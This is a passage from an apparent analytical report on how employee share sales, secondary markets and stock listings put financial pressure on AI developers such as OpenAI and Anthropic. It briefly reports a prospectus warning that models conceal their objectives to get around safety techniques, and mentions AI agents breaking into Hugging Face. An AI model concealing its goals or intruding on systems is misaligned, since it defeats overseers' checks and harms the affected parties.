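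OpenAI also warned departing employees who refused to sign the exit papers that they would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat was nearly as serious as taking the shares away, because OpenAI had no plans to go public at the time and company-approved sales were the only practical way to turn shares into cash.

Altman responded on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and said he had not known about the threat but should have. Business Insider described April 2023 incorporation papers, published by Vox, that Altman had signed for the company that managed OpenAI's staff shares. The papers gave OpenAI sweeping powers over those shares. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed such documents too. Altman's signature means he had the chance to read the relevant passages, though he may not have done so.

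OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. But OpenAI's documents also let it buy back a former employee's shares at any time for their "fair market value". Staff had told the tax authorities that their shares had a fair market value of $0 when they received them, so some feared that OpenAI could take the shares for nothing. OpenAI said it had never done this.

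A spokesperson also said that all eligible staff had received the same price in past sales, whatever they had signed when they left. The exit papers threatened otherwise, but the statement could be true if OpenAI never carried out the threat. An employee with a week to decide could not have known that, so the threat could still have silenced people.

In June, OpenAI changed its rules for future sales, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported:

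| | Before | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for former staff | $2m in at least two sales, against $10m for current staff | Same as current staff |
| Former staff who worked for rivals | Excluded from tender offers and left to arrange private sales | Same as other former staff |
| Forced buyback at "fair market value" | At OpenAI's sole discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it |
| Staff want to sell more than investors will buy | – | Current staff sell first |

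OpenAI had defended the separate treatment of rivals' staff on the ground that participants in a tender offer receive confidential information about the company.

The rule for oversubscribed sales kept part of the old difference between current and former employees. Goldman reported that before the SoftBank purchase that December, OpenAI promised every eligible current employee the chance to sell $10 million of shares but guaranteed former employees only $2 million. Former employees could sell more if SoftBank's offer was large enough to cover it. Holders had up to $2 billion of shares eligible for sale, but SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. OpenAI had also ended its ban on rivals' staff, so three of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei, seemed to qualify if they still held OpenAI shares.

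Anyone assessing another developer should ask for its exit agreement as well as the terms of its share sale. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep wide discretion over how they treat staff shares. A policy of equal treatment is weaker than a contractual right to it, because managers can change the policy just before the next sale.

### Whether selling makes staff more candid

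Employees with cash savings can object or resign more easily, because they can go without a salary and risk losing unvested shares. Unsold shares can discourage people from speaking out in two ways, one much stronger than the other.

A company's control over who may sell shares discourages employees from speaking out more than the risk to the share price does. If the Tern engineer criticises the company in public and its shares fall by 1%, her remaining $8 million in shares loses $80,000, and a single critic will rarely move the price even that much. But if Tern can bar her from the next sale for speaking out, she cannot turn any of the $8 million into cash. A company that wants staff to raise concerns should therefore guarantee critics and leavers equal access to its sales. This would probably do more than raising the amount each person may sell.

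A company has less control over share sales after it lists, because employees can then sell to anyone. Anthropic still requires most of its staff to schedule later sales in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them, according to Mint. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also reduces what employees gain by keeping quiet about a problem in the last few weeks before a sale, because the date and price are already fixed.

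The June 2024 open letter from AI company staff calling for better whistleblower protection fits the idea that people speak more freely after they leave. CNBC (2024) reported that four current OpenAI employees signed it, all anonymously, along with seven former employees, at least five of whom gave their names. But current employees could also lose their jobs, so the letter does not isolate the effect of shares. Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, does not control who buys its employees' shares on the open market, but one signature is very little evidence.

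Some people spoke out even though they could have lost a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 without signing the extra confidentiality terms, and then signed the open letter by name. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", before OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to leavers' shares. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, according to Fortune (2025). Any of them who still owned shares was probably arguing against their own financial interest, because investors wanted OpenAI to change its structure.

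Two resignations in 2026 are test cases for the newer rules. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

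The dates fit the idea that cash frees people to leave. Coxon resigned about five months after Anthropic's staff sale, and Robinson resigned within about two months of OpenAI's buyback. But sales are now so frequent that almost any resignation would come soon after one. To draw a conclusion, an outsider would need to know whether Coxon and Robinson were eligible to sell, how much they sold and what they gave up by leaving.

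The timing of Coxon's warning is harder to reconcile with the idea that unsold shares keep people quiet. It came about two months before Anthropic's listing, when staff had the most to lose from bad publicity. Anthropic's option holders, who have the right to buy shares at a low fixed price, had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The listing price does not suggest that the warning cost them much. By mid-October, some investors had lowered their expected valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which could have had many causes, but Anthropic still sold its shares above its first proposed price range.

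These cases cannot show how many people kept quiet, because we only see those who spoke. A developer could learn more from its own records by comparing employees who joined just before and just after the cutoff for a sale. Under a two-year rule, for example, employees who joined 25 months before the sale can sell and those who joined 23 months before cannot, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the longer-serving group then raised more safety concerns, or resigned over them more often, the cash would be the likely reason. If that group raised fewer, the company would have evidence that its sales were keeping staff content and quiet.

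## Judging outside funds' demand for existing shares

A company that organises a tender offer knows who is buying, but many other trades in its shares go through brokers and funds it never deals with. The buyers at the end of these chains usually gain no votes, and the company receives none of their money, yet their bids can produce the valuation reported in headlines.

Nobody knows how large this market is. Zheng and Wilkins (2026), in *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch*, estimated that holders sold $90–124 billion of shares in American start-ups in the year to June 2026. They could trace only $29.7 billion of that to tender offers, trading platforms and brokers, and calculated the rest by assuming how likely different holders were to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic account for the whole gap between the low and high figures.

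### What the buyer owns

Many of these trades go through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold one company's shares for several investors. On Caplight, a firm that tracks private share trades, trades through SPVs that hold shares directly have overtaken ordinary share purchases by value this year.

| Route | What the buyer owns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase through a broker | Shares, in the buyer's own name on the company's register | The company refuses consent, or buys the shares itself at the agreed price |
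| SPV | Units in an entity that holds the shares | High fees, or a transfer the company never approved |
| SPV that buys into another SPV | Units in an entity that holds other units | Fees at every layer, and no way to check that the shares exist |
| Forward contract | A holder's promise to hand over shares later, often after a listing | The holder refuses or cannot deliver |
| Fund open to the public | Part of a fund that holds the developer's shares among others | Little exposure, or a price above the value of the holdings |
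| Token | A digital claim on whoever issued it | The issuer may own no shares |

Units in an SPV can change hands without any change to the company's register. Garfinkle (2026) explained in *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning* that the developer often can't see these trades.

Public funds are easier to check because they publish their holdings. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) counted 15 Fidelity funds that together held about $76 million of Anthropic shares. Investors in a fund that trades on an exchange also risk overpaying for the fund's own shares. If the fund owns $100 million of assets but its shares trade at a total value of $150 million, investors who buy at that price lose a third of their money when the premium disappears, even if the developer's share price stays the same.

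Even when the shares are real, fees can take much of the gain. Wallstreetcn's *SpaceX即将上市，但先别急着开香槟*, a Chinese version of a Forbes article, describes a $2 million investment through three layers of SPVs, each charging 2% a year and 20% of profits. If the holding grows to $10 million in two years, nearly $5 million goes to the middlemen. Most of that comes from the 20% charges, since taking 20% three times leaves the investor 51% of the profit.

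An anonymous market insider described worse terms in Garfinkle (2026), *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*, with fees of 20% at the start and 2% a year, plus more than 30% of profits. Over five years, the fixed fees would take $30,000 of a $100,000 investment, so the shares would have to rise roughly 40% for the buyer to break even.

A buyer can also find that the purchase has no legal force. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO distinguishes a voidable contract, which stands until one side cancels it, from a void one, which never existed in law. If shares bought for $100,000 in a void deal rise to $5 million, a seller who still holds them could gain $4.9 million by returning the payment and keeping the shares. OnlyCFO expects most such deals to settle quietly after a listing.

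Some sellers may never have had the shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, alleges that one adviser took about $1.1 million from six investors in April 2024, partly to buy OpenAI shares. That purchase had fallen through the month before, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and OpenAI Investors Allegedly Lost Millions*. The adviser's fund never acquired the shares, and only three of the six investors got back all or nearly all of their money. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

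### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI requires its written consent before a holder transfers equity directly or indirectly. OpenAI (2025) applies this rule to SPVs, tokens and forward contracts, and warns that unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity". So an employee who sells through an unapproved SPV risks their own shares as well as the buyer's money.

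Anthropic (2026) treats any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in it, as void unless its board approves. It bars SPVs from acquiring the stock and tells readers to assume that any indirect offer is invalid. In May, Anthropic named eight firms that it had not authorised. Two of them, Forge and Hiive, replied that they handled only approved transfers, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). By mid-July only Unicorns Exchange remained on the list, though Anthropic says that removing a firm does not mean it approves that firm's deals.

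Anthropic would struggle to enforce the ban fully. Some SPVs hold only a contract with an approved shareholder, which the company may never see. Axios also noted that under Delaware law, a new transfer restriction binds existing holders only if they accept it. A legal fight could have delayed Anthropic's listing. Zheng and Wilkins expected Anthropic to leave existing SPVs alone and examine new ones more closely. The warnings still matter to buyers, because the company can ignore a claim without going to court, leaving the buyer to recover the money from the seller.

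### How a few trades produce a trillion-dollar price

Trades on Caplight in July 2026 implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Business Insider. Glen Anderson, who runs the broker Rainmaker Securities, said Anthropic trades were rare "because no one's selling".

Tern, the imaginary developer, shows how scarcity produces such a figure. It has 120 million shares, and the last sale, at $40, implied a value of $4.8 billion. Four funds now want to buy. One will pay $100 a share for up to 100,000 shares, another $80 for 500,000, a third $60 for 2 million and the last $50 for 10 million. The headline depends on how many shares the holders offer:

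| Shares offered | Highest price at which all of them sell | Implied value of Tern | Money that changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $100 | $12bn | $5m |
| 1 million | $60 | $7.2bn | $60m |
| 10 million | $50 | $6bn | $500m |

The funds' demand is the same in every row. A $5 million trade adds $7.2 billion to Tern's apparent value, but Tern could not raise $1 billion, or anything close to it, at $100 a share.

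A $50 million block of Anthropic shares at the July price was about 0.004% of the company. *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Caplight's chief executive had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic between April and early September. If all of that interest had led to purchases, the buyers would have owned roughly 0.1% of the company. In November's listing, by contrast, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $94 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

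A reader should find out whether anyone paid a reported price before relying on it. The evidence for a $1 trillion valuation of Anthropic in April included a shareholder's asking price of $1.15 trillion and a fund's bid of $1.05 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026). Other figures come from a formula. In December 2024 Notice.co calculated a price of $44.56 a share for Anthropic, while Fidelity and ARK valued their holdings at about $30 a share. Fees also raise the effective price. A buyer who pays a 10% fee on shares priced at a $1.2 trillion valuation is in effect buying at a $1.32 trillion valuation.

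The number of shares in the calculation can change the answer even more. Shortly before the listing, a column in The Business Times noted that the middle of Anthropic's price range implied a valuation of $968 billion on shares already in issue, "flat on May's private round". Counting options and other rights to new shares gave about $1.4 trillion. Comparing prices per share avoids this confusion. May's investors paid roughly $62 a share, so the final price of $83 was about a third higher.

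The 2026 record suggests that these prices are informative but can be wrong by a wide margin. In the table below, the first September figure comes from Garfinkle and the second from Kitson (2026), *Anthropic’s value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom*.

| Outside price in 2026 | Next price in a large sale by the company | Outside price compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: about $1tn | $965bn (May) | 4% higher |
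| Anthropic, July: $1.2tn | about $1.5tn (November) | 20% lower |
| Anthropic, early September: $1.3–1.4tn | about $1.5tn (November) | about 10% lower |
| Anthropic, mid-September: over $2tn | about $1.5tn (November) | at least 33% higher |

The April price was a much better guide to the May round than the official February valuation of $380 billion. The July gap is weaker evidence because Anthropic's revenue kept growing between July and the listing. The two September figures differed by more than $600 billion although they were about two weeks apart, so a single quoted price is not very reliable.

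Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, so Dina (2026) goes too far in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* by claiming that a lack of sellers was pushing the price up without new revenue to justify it. Scarcity probably exaggerated a rise that had a real cause. In the first quarter, sellers of OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers five to one on Caplight, and a shortage of buyers can make a company look cheaper than it is.

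### Whether the demand reaches managers

Holders of SPV units can't vote on Anthropic's directors, and the company's managers may not know they exist, so they can influence the company only through the share price.

Outside demand for existing shares can affect a developer most clearly through its next primary round. In April, outside bids put Anthropic's value at more than two and a half times its February valuation. Late that month, the company gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to put in, and Garfinkle reported that this was highly unusual. In May, they agreed to a $965 billion valuation. The outside bids gave Anthropic a reason to ask for a higher price, but its revenue was also growing extremely fast, and both prices may simply reflect that growth.

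OpenAI's record makes the link between the price of existing shares and new fundraising look weaker. Early this year, bids for its existing shares were often below its last official valuation, yet it still raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Large investors can see a company's accounts and negotiate terms directly, so they have less need to rely on the price of a small trade.

If managers did treat the July price as a minimum for Anthropic's next round, annual revenue would have to reach $241 billion after five years, instead of $194 billion, for investors to earn 15% a year by selling at ten times revenue.

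Outside prices also change what staff think their shares are worth. Anthropic's April staff sale used the February price, so outside bids did not set what sellers received. But the bids may have affected how many people sold, since staff sold less than buyers were ready to take. Any employees who kept shares because of the outside price had more to lose from a delayed product than if they had sold.

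The same trades can hurt new recruits. Companies use an appraisal of their shares to set the price at which staff may exercise options, and OnlyCFO warns that free outside trading would raise that appraisal. If Tern's shares reach $100, a recruit with 10,000 options gains $800,000 if the exercise price is $20 but only $400,000 if it is $60. Managers therefore have a reason to restrict outside trading even if they welcome the publicity. This argument rests on how appraisals work, and OnlyCFO gives no example from either developer.

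Outside trading can affect when a company lists, because US law requires a large private company to start publishing regular accounts once it has more than 2,000 registered shareholders. The limit was 500 until 2012, and according to Wallstreetcn, that lower limit was one reason Facebook listed that year. An SPV normally counts as one holder, which helps companies stay private for longer. But regulators can count an SPV's investors individually if it exists mainly to avoid the rule, so a developer with many investors behind SPVs has some reason to list before regulators investigate.

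Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing about three weeks after the May warning. It may have issued the warning to put its shareholder records in order first. But Anthropic also needed capital and its staff wanted to sell shares, so we can't conclude from the dates that outside trading hurried the listing.

### The stake that FTX sold

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic and held about 7.8% of it when the exchange's bankruptcy estate asked a court for permission to sell, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The estate had to raise cash for creditors. In its first sale, in 2024, it agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, as The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported. That sum paid for two-thirds of the stake, although Smalera gives it as the price of the whole. The estate raised about $1.3 billion in all,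 according to OnlyCFO.

The buyers paid about $30 a share, the same as investors in Anthropic's round that January. FTX had paid about $11.30. Demand was strong enough that FTX did not have to accept a discount, even though it was a forced seller.

The sale of FTX's stake barely changed who controlled Anthropic. The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi investment company, acquired 16.6 million shares, or about 2.9% of Anthropic. Splitting the stake left each buyer with less influence than FTX had, and Anthropic's structure was already giving a trust with no financial interest the power to elect a growing share of the board. In the forum discussion *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one participant guessed that FTX's shares might carry no votes, in which case the sale transferred none, but the terms were not public.

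Anthropic also had some say over who bought the shares. OnlyCFO reports that most of the FTX shares went to SPVs and that Anthropic waived its right to buy the shares itself, though it later said that it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock. Many of these SPVs then sold interests to wealthy families and small investors, some of whom resold them. Anthropic's rules treat the later transfers as void. A regulator trying to learn who profits from Anthropic's growth would therefore have to trace the money well past the buyers named in the court records.

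## Judging a stock market listing

A private developer's share price is set a few times a year, when it raises money or lets staff sell shares. After a listing, anyone with a brokerage account can trade the shares, and the price changes throughout the trading day. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

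### What changes when shares trade every day

Listed American companies publish their results every quarter. Analysts at banks and research firms forecast those results, and a company's shares often fall when it misses the forecasts, even if it is growing quickly.

Suppose Tern has listed at $100 a share, so its 120 million shares are worth $12 billion. Analysts expect $500 million of revenue this quarter, but Tern holds back a new model for three weeks of safety tests, which moves $40 million of sales into the next quarter. It reports $460 million, and the shares fall 10%. Shareholders have lost $1.2 billion on paper because $40 million of sales will arrive late. Tern could have limited the fall by warning analysts early. Without that warning, its managers have a strong reason to launch the model before the quarter ends.

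SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts something similar for Anthropic. If OpenAI releases a stronger model first, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe, and investors may be hostile on its earnings calls. Nobody can test this prediction yet because Anthropic has not published a quarterly report since it listed.

The reaction to OpenAI's latest sales figures shows how much investors care about growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reported that shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, fell as much as 10% on the news. OpenAI was not listed, but if it had been, its staff would have seen their own wealth change that day.

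Staff at listed companies see such changes constantly. An employee's 100,000 Anthropic shares were worth $8.2 million on 24 November and $12.6 million on 4 December. Someone whose pay changes that much is likely to watch the price and notice which company decisions seem to move it.

A listing also makes it easier to raise money. A listed company can sell new shares to many buyers within days, as Alphabet did in June, so it has less need for conditional funding promises like the one SoftBank made to OpenAI in 2025. But it raises less per share when its share price is low, so managers who expect the company to sell more shares soon have a reason to avoid bad news.

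### Who received the money from Anthropic's offering

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The price was above its first proposed range of $70 to $78. The banks then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, and Anthropic sold about $26 billion of stock privately at the same price.

| Seller | Shares | Proceeds before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the main offering | 956.4m | $79.4bn |
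| Anthropic's seven founders | 23.6m | $2.0bn |
| Anthropic, through the banks' option | 147m | $12.2bn |
| Anthropic, in the private placement | about 313m | about $26bn |

Most of the private placement went to suppliers. Google bought $10 billion of stock, and Nvidia agreed to buy the same amount, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). About a sixth of Anthropic's new money therefore came from two companies that earn more when it buys more chips.

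Anthropic received about $117.5 billion from the listing before fees, enough to pay for roughly one year of computing at the rate its contracts require from late 2027. Google's and Amazon's earlier funding promises depended on revenue or computing targets, but Anthropic already has this money. In this respect, the listing made it easier for Anthropic to delay a model.

The founders were the only holders who sold existing shares in the offering. Each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, and together their shares made up 2.4% of the offering. They seem to have chosen a sum of money first, because 3,378,378 shares at $74, the middle of the first price range, come to almost exactly $250 million.

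Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares and that each founder still holds about 237 million. At the 4 December price of $126, a 1% fall would cost each founder roughly $300 million, more than each made from the sale. The sale secured the founders' personal finances but did little to change how much they would gain from a higher price.

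The founders' next chance to sell matters far more than the November sale. About 180 days after the listing, in May 2027, each founder may sell 29% of their remaining shares. At $126 a share, that would be worth $8.7 billion, about 31 times as much as the November sale. The date is therefore relevant to any study of Anthropic's release decisions next spring.

Other insiders, including staff, could sell 10% of their restricted shares from the first trade, up to 315 million shares in total. Employees don't have to report their trades, so outsiders don't know how many sold. Anthropic's eight directors and senior officers must report theirs, and by 26 November none had reported a sale on the open market. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at $83.

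Staff may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, probably early next year. Anthropic has said it will delay its next model further if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. That decision may come weeks before many employees get their largest chance so far to sell.

### Eleven days of trading

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
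| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% lower |
| 25 November, lowest trade | $73.85 | 11% lower |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | 11% higher |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | 52% higher |

The later prices come from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock report, and the low of 25 November also appears in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and many therefore had to buy on the open market. Those who bought at the first trade were down 27% by 24 November and up 13% by 4 December.

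By the first day's close, the 956 million shares that Anthropic sold in the main offering were worth $13.6 billion more than buyers had paid for them. Three trading days later they were worth $1 billion less than buyers had paid, so whether the banks sold the shares too cheaply depends on which day's price is used.

At $126, buyers are paying about twice what investors paid in May. Under the same assumptions (a 15% yearly return over five years and a price of ten times revenue), they need Anthropic's annual revenue to reach roughly $390 billion instead of $194 billion.

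Index funds buy shares regardless of opinions about Anthropic, because they copy a published list of companies and must buy whatever joins it. Anthropic will enter the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and the bank JPMorgan estimates funds will then have to buy $12.7 billion of its shares. That is about 101 million shares, less than half a day's trading at last week's pace. Index funds would not sell because a model was late, so they put less pressure on managers than most shareholders do.

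### SpaceX, MiniMax and OpenAI's postponement

SpaceX's shares took 21 trading sessions to fall below their June listing price, whereas Anthropic's took four, according to Novaknown. SpaceX's share price is a poor measure of xAI, which makes up only about a seventh of the company's value. If a safety failure cut xAI's value by a tenth, SpaceX's would fall by only about 1.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. xAI's managers are therefore less exposed than Anthropic's to the market's view of a particular model.

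MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong, is at the other extreme, because almost all its value depends on its models. Its shares rose by almost 50% in early December after it released a new model to strong reviews, then lost part of that gain. A rise like that gives its managers good reason to release the next model sooner.

OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a listing in June and announced on 8 June that it had not chosen a date, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The New York Times reported later that month that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A leading consideration was that SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, or earlier if the business kept accelerating.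 She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave it flexibility (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*).

On 11 September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety", and said OpenAI felt no pressure to list. OpenAI was already planning for a 2027 listing before he gave that reason, so safety can explain at most why he ruled out an earlier date. Weak markets and ample cash would have been enough to justify most of the wait.

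Altman's argument deserves attention even if it was not the main reason for the wait. He said OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If he is right that this is easier before a listing, Anthropic accepted a disadvantage in November that OpenAI has so far avoided. OpenAI's wait may also delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

### What research on listed companies found

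Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that filed for a listing and completed it with companies that filed and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so a direct comparison would mislead. To account for this, Bernstein used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research, so it works somewhat like random assignment.

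After companies listed, the quality of their own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% relative to that of companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained did less influential work. The listed companies kept innovating, but they did so partly by hiring new inventors and buying more technology from outside.

The finding on departures probably applies to Anthropic, because the founders' majority of the ordinary votes doesn't stop a rich researcher from resigning. But Anthropic's staff could already sell shares privately, so the listing may change less for them than it did for inventors who had never sold any. Patent citations measure commercial technology, and nobody knows whether safety research would suffer as much.

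In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested 6.8% of their total assets on average, and the listed ones 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Asker and colleagues concluded that pressure for short-term results probably held back investment at listed companies. The design is weaker than Bernstein's, because companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ from private ones in ways that size and industry don't capture.

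The private companies in the comparison with listed ones mostly had a few owners and no outside investors to please. By contrast, OpenAI, and Anthropic before its listing, have had dozens of investors and a new share price every few months. The comparison may therefore overstate what a listing changes at a frontier developer. A listing should also matter less where founders control the company, since other shareholders can't vote out the managers. Meta, which is listed but controlled by its founder, has been willing to spend more on AI than its business brings in.

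A stock market listing is a greater risk to work that produces no visible result before the next earnings report, including much long-term safety research, than to total investment. Total investment may not fall, since investors in AI companies currently reward heavy spending.

### What one price move can show

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The shares rose about 7% at the open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9% higher (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), adding more than $190 billion to Anthropic's market value that day.

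That day's trading doesn't show that investors reward caution, because several other things happened around the same time. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global lists at the day's close, so index funds had to buy. An analyst at GF Securities forecast strong revenue growth. The shares had also risen 11% on the previous trading day, before Amodei's announcement.

In addition, investors who had read Anthropic's prospectus already knew most of what they heard on 30 November. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the company had disclosed in it on 26 October that it had delayed training a new model "for more than a month".

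Researchers try to isolate the effect of news by subtracting the price movement they would have expected without it. If Tern's shares usually move twice as far as the market and the market rises 2%, the shares should rise about 4% with no news. If they rise 5% on the day Tern announces a delay, the announcement explains at most one percentage point. This method needs a long record of normal movements, and Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading.

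Even a perfect record might not have helped, because the likely cost of the delay is so small relative to Anthropic's value. On the earlier estimate, a model that arrived a quarter late would cost Anthropic about $22 billion of revenue over a year, so a six-week delay would cost roughly $10 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion on the Friday before the announcement, so its shares would have fallen by less than 1% if investors had counted the whole $10 billion as a loss. Nobody could detect a fall that small in a price that moves by 8% or more on some days.

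The 30 November rise does show that investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, and Anthropic's managers now know that. If someone inside the company argues next year that the market will punish a postponement, a colleague can point to this day. The belief that investors tolerate caution could change decisions even if the rise was a coincidence. Managers could also conclude that the announcement of a delay, rather than the delay itself, raises the share price.

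| News | Share price | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training, 30 November | Anthropic up 15.9% | Index funds, an analyst's forecast, a rally already under way |
| Anthropic backs a US push for stronger encryption, early December | Anthropic up 8.3% on 3 December | Nvidia's chief executive returned to his job |
| OpenAI falls short of its revenue target, 4 December | SoftBank down as much as 10%; Anthropic up 4.1% | Weak confidence in AI shares after November's falls |
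| MiniMax releases a model, early December | MiniMax up almost 50% at its peak | None reported |

Conclusions drawn from a share price can reverse within a day, as happened with Anthropic on 4 December. The price first fell from $121.04 to $111.52, apparently because investors took OpenAI's shortfall as bad news for the whole industry. The shares then closed at a record, seemingly because investors decided that a weaker rival was good for Anthropic.

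There is almost no evidence yet on how markets treat a serious safety incident at an independent developer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares when AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face in the summer, or when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down in September. Rolfes, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects failures to hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs and lost trust among business customers. If so, shareholders have a financial reason to want some safety work, particularly work that prevents harm to paying customers.

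That reason gets weaker as the possible harm gets larger. thezvi notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would "perform identically". Investors can't protect themselves from such an outcome by selling, so managers get no useful warning of it from the share price.

### Whether disclosure is worth the pressure

Outsiders learn far more about a company that lists its shares. Anthropic's prospectus is the main source on its computing contracts, losses and founders' share sales, while comparable figures for OpenAI mostly reach the public through unnamed sources. A prospectus gives a regulator or trustee much better evidence for judging the pressure on managers.

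Anthropic's prospectus gives 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length alone is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Thorough disclosure also helps protect companies from lawsuits, because buyers find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about.

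Some of the details are still useful. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident. Investors could ask about these warnings on an earnings call.

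thezvi read the prospectus closely and thought it too mild. In that reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so the criticism has some force. Lawyers who must defend every sentence in court tend to prefer cautious wording, and a company may become less frank in its filings than its own staff are in public.

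Listing rules also limited what Anthropic could say while many people were deciding whether to invest in it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company declined to answer questions about its prospectus, citing the quiet period, when regulators restrict what a company may say before it sells shares.

The training delay shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. Anthropic could face lawsuits over a false statement about the delay in its prospectus, and shareholders can also sue over misleading statements elsewhere, including in a chief executive's essay. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did move something. But outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often "given up revenue" for its mission. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds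 this true of some decisions but not others.

Anthropic's first annual report, due in 2027, could make such claims easier to check by giving the planned and actual start dates of the training run, the reason for each change, and an estimate of the revenue lost. Shareholders could then compare the next delay with this one, and an executive who invented a date would be taking a legal risk.

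## Checking whether governance rules limit investor pressure

Several developers have adopted rules that are meant to let their leaders turn down money. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who actually gets to say no when commercial interests and safety collide. Four questions help answer that for any protective rule:

1. Who can use it, and how quickly?
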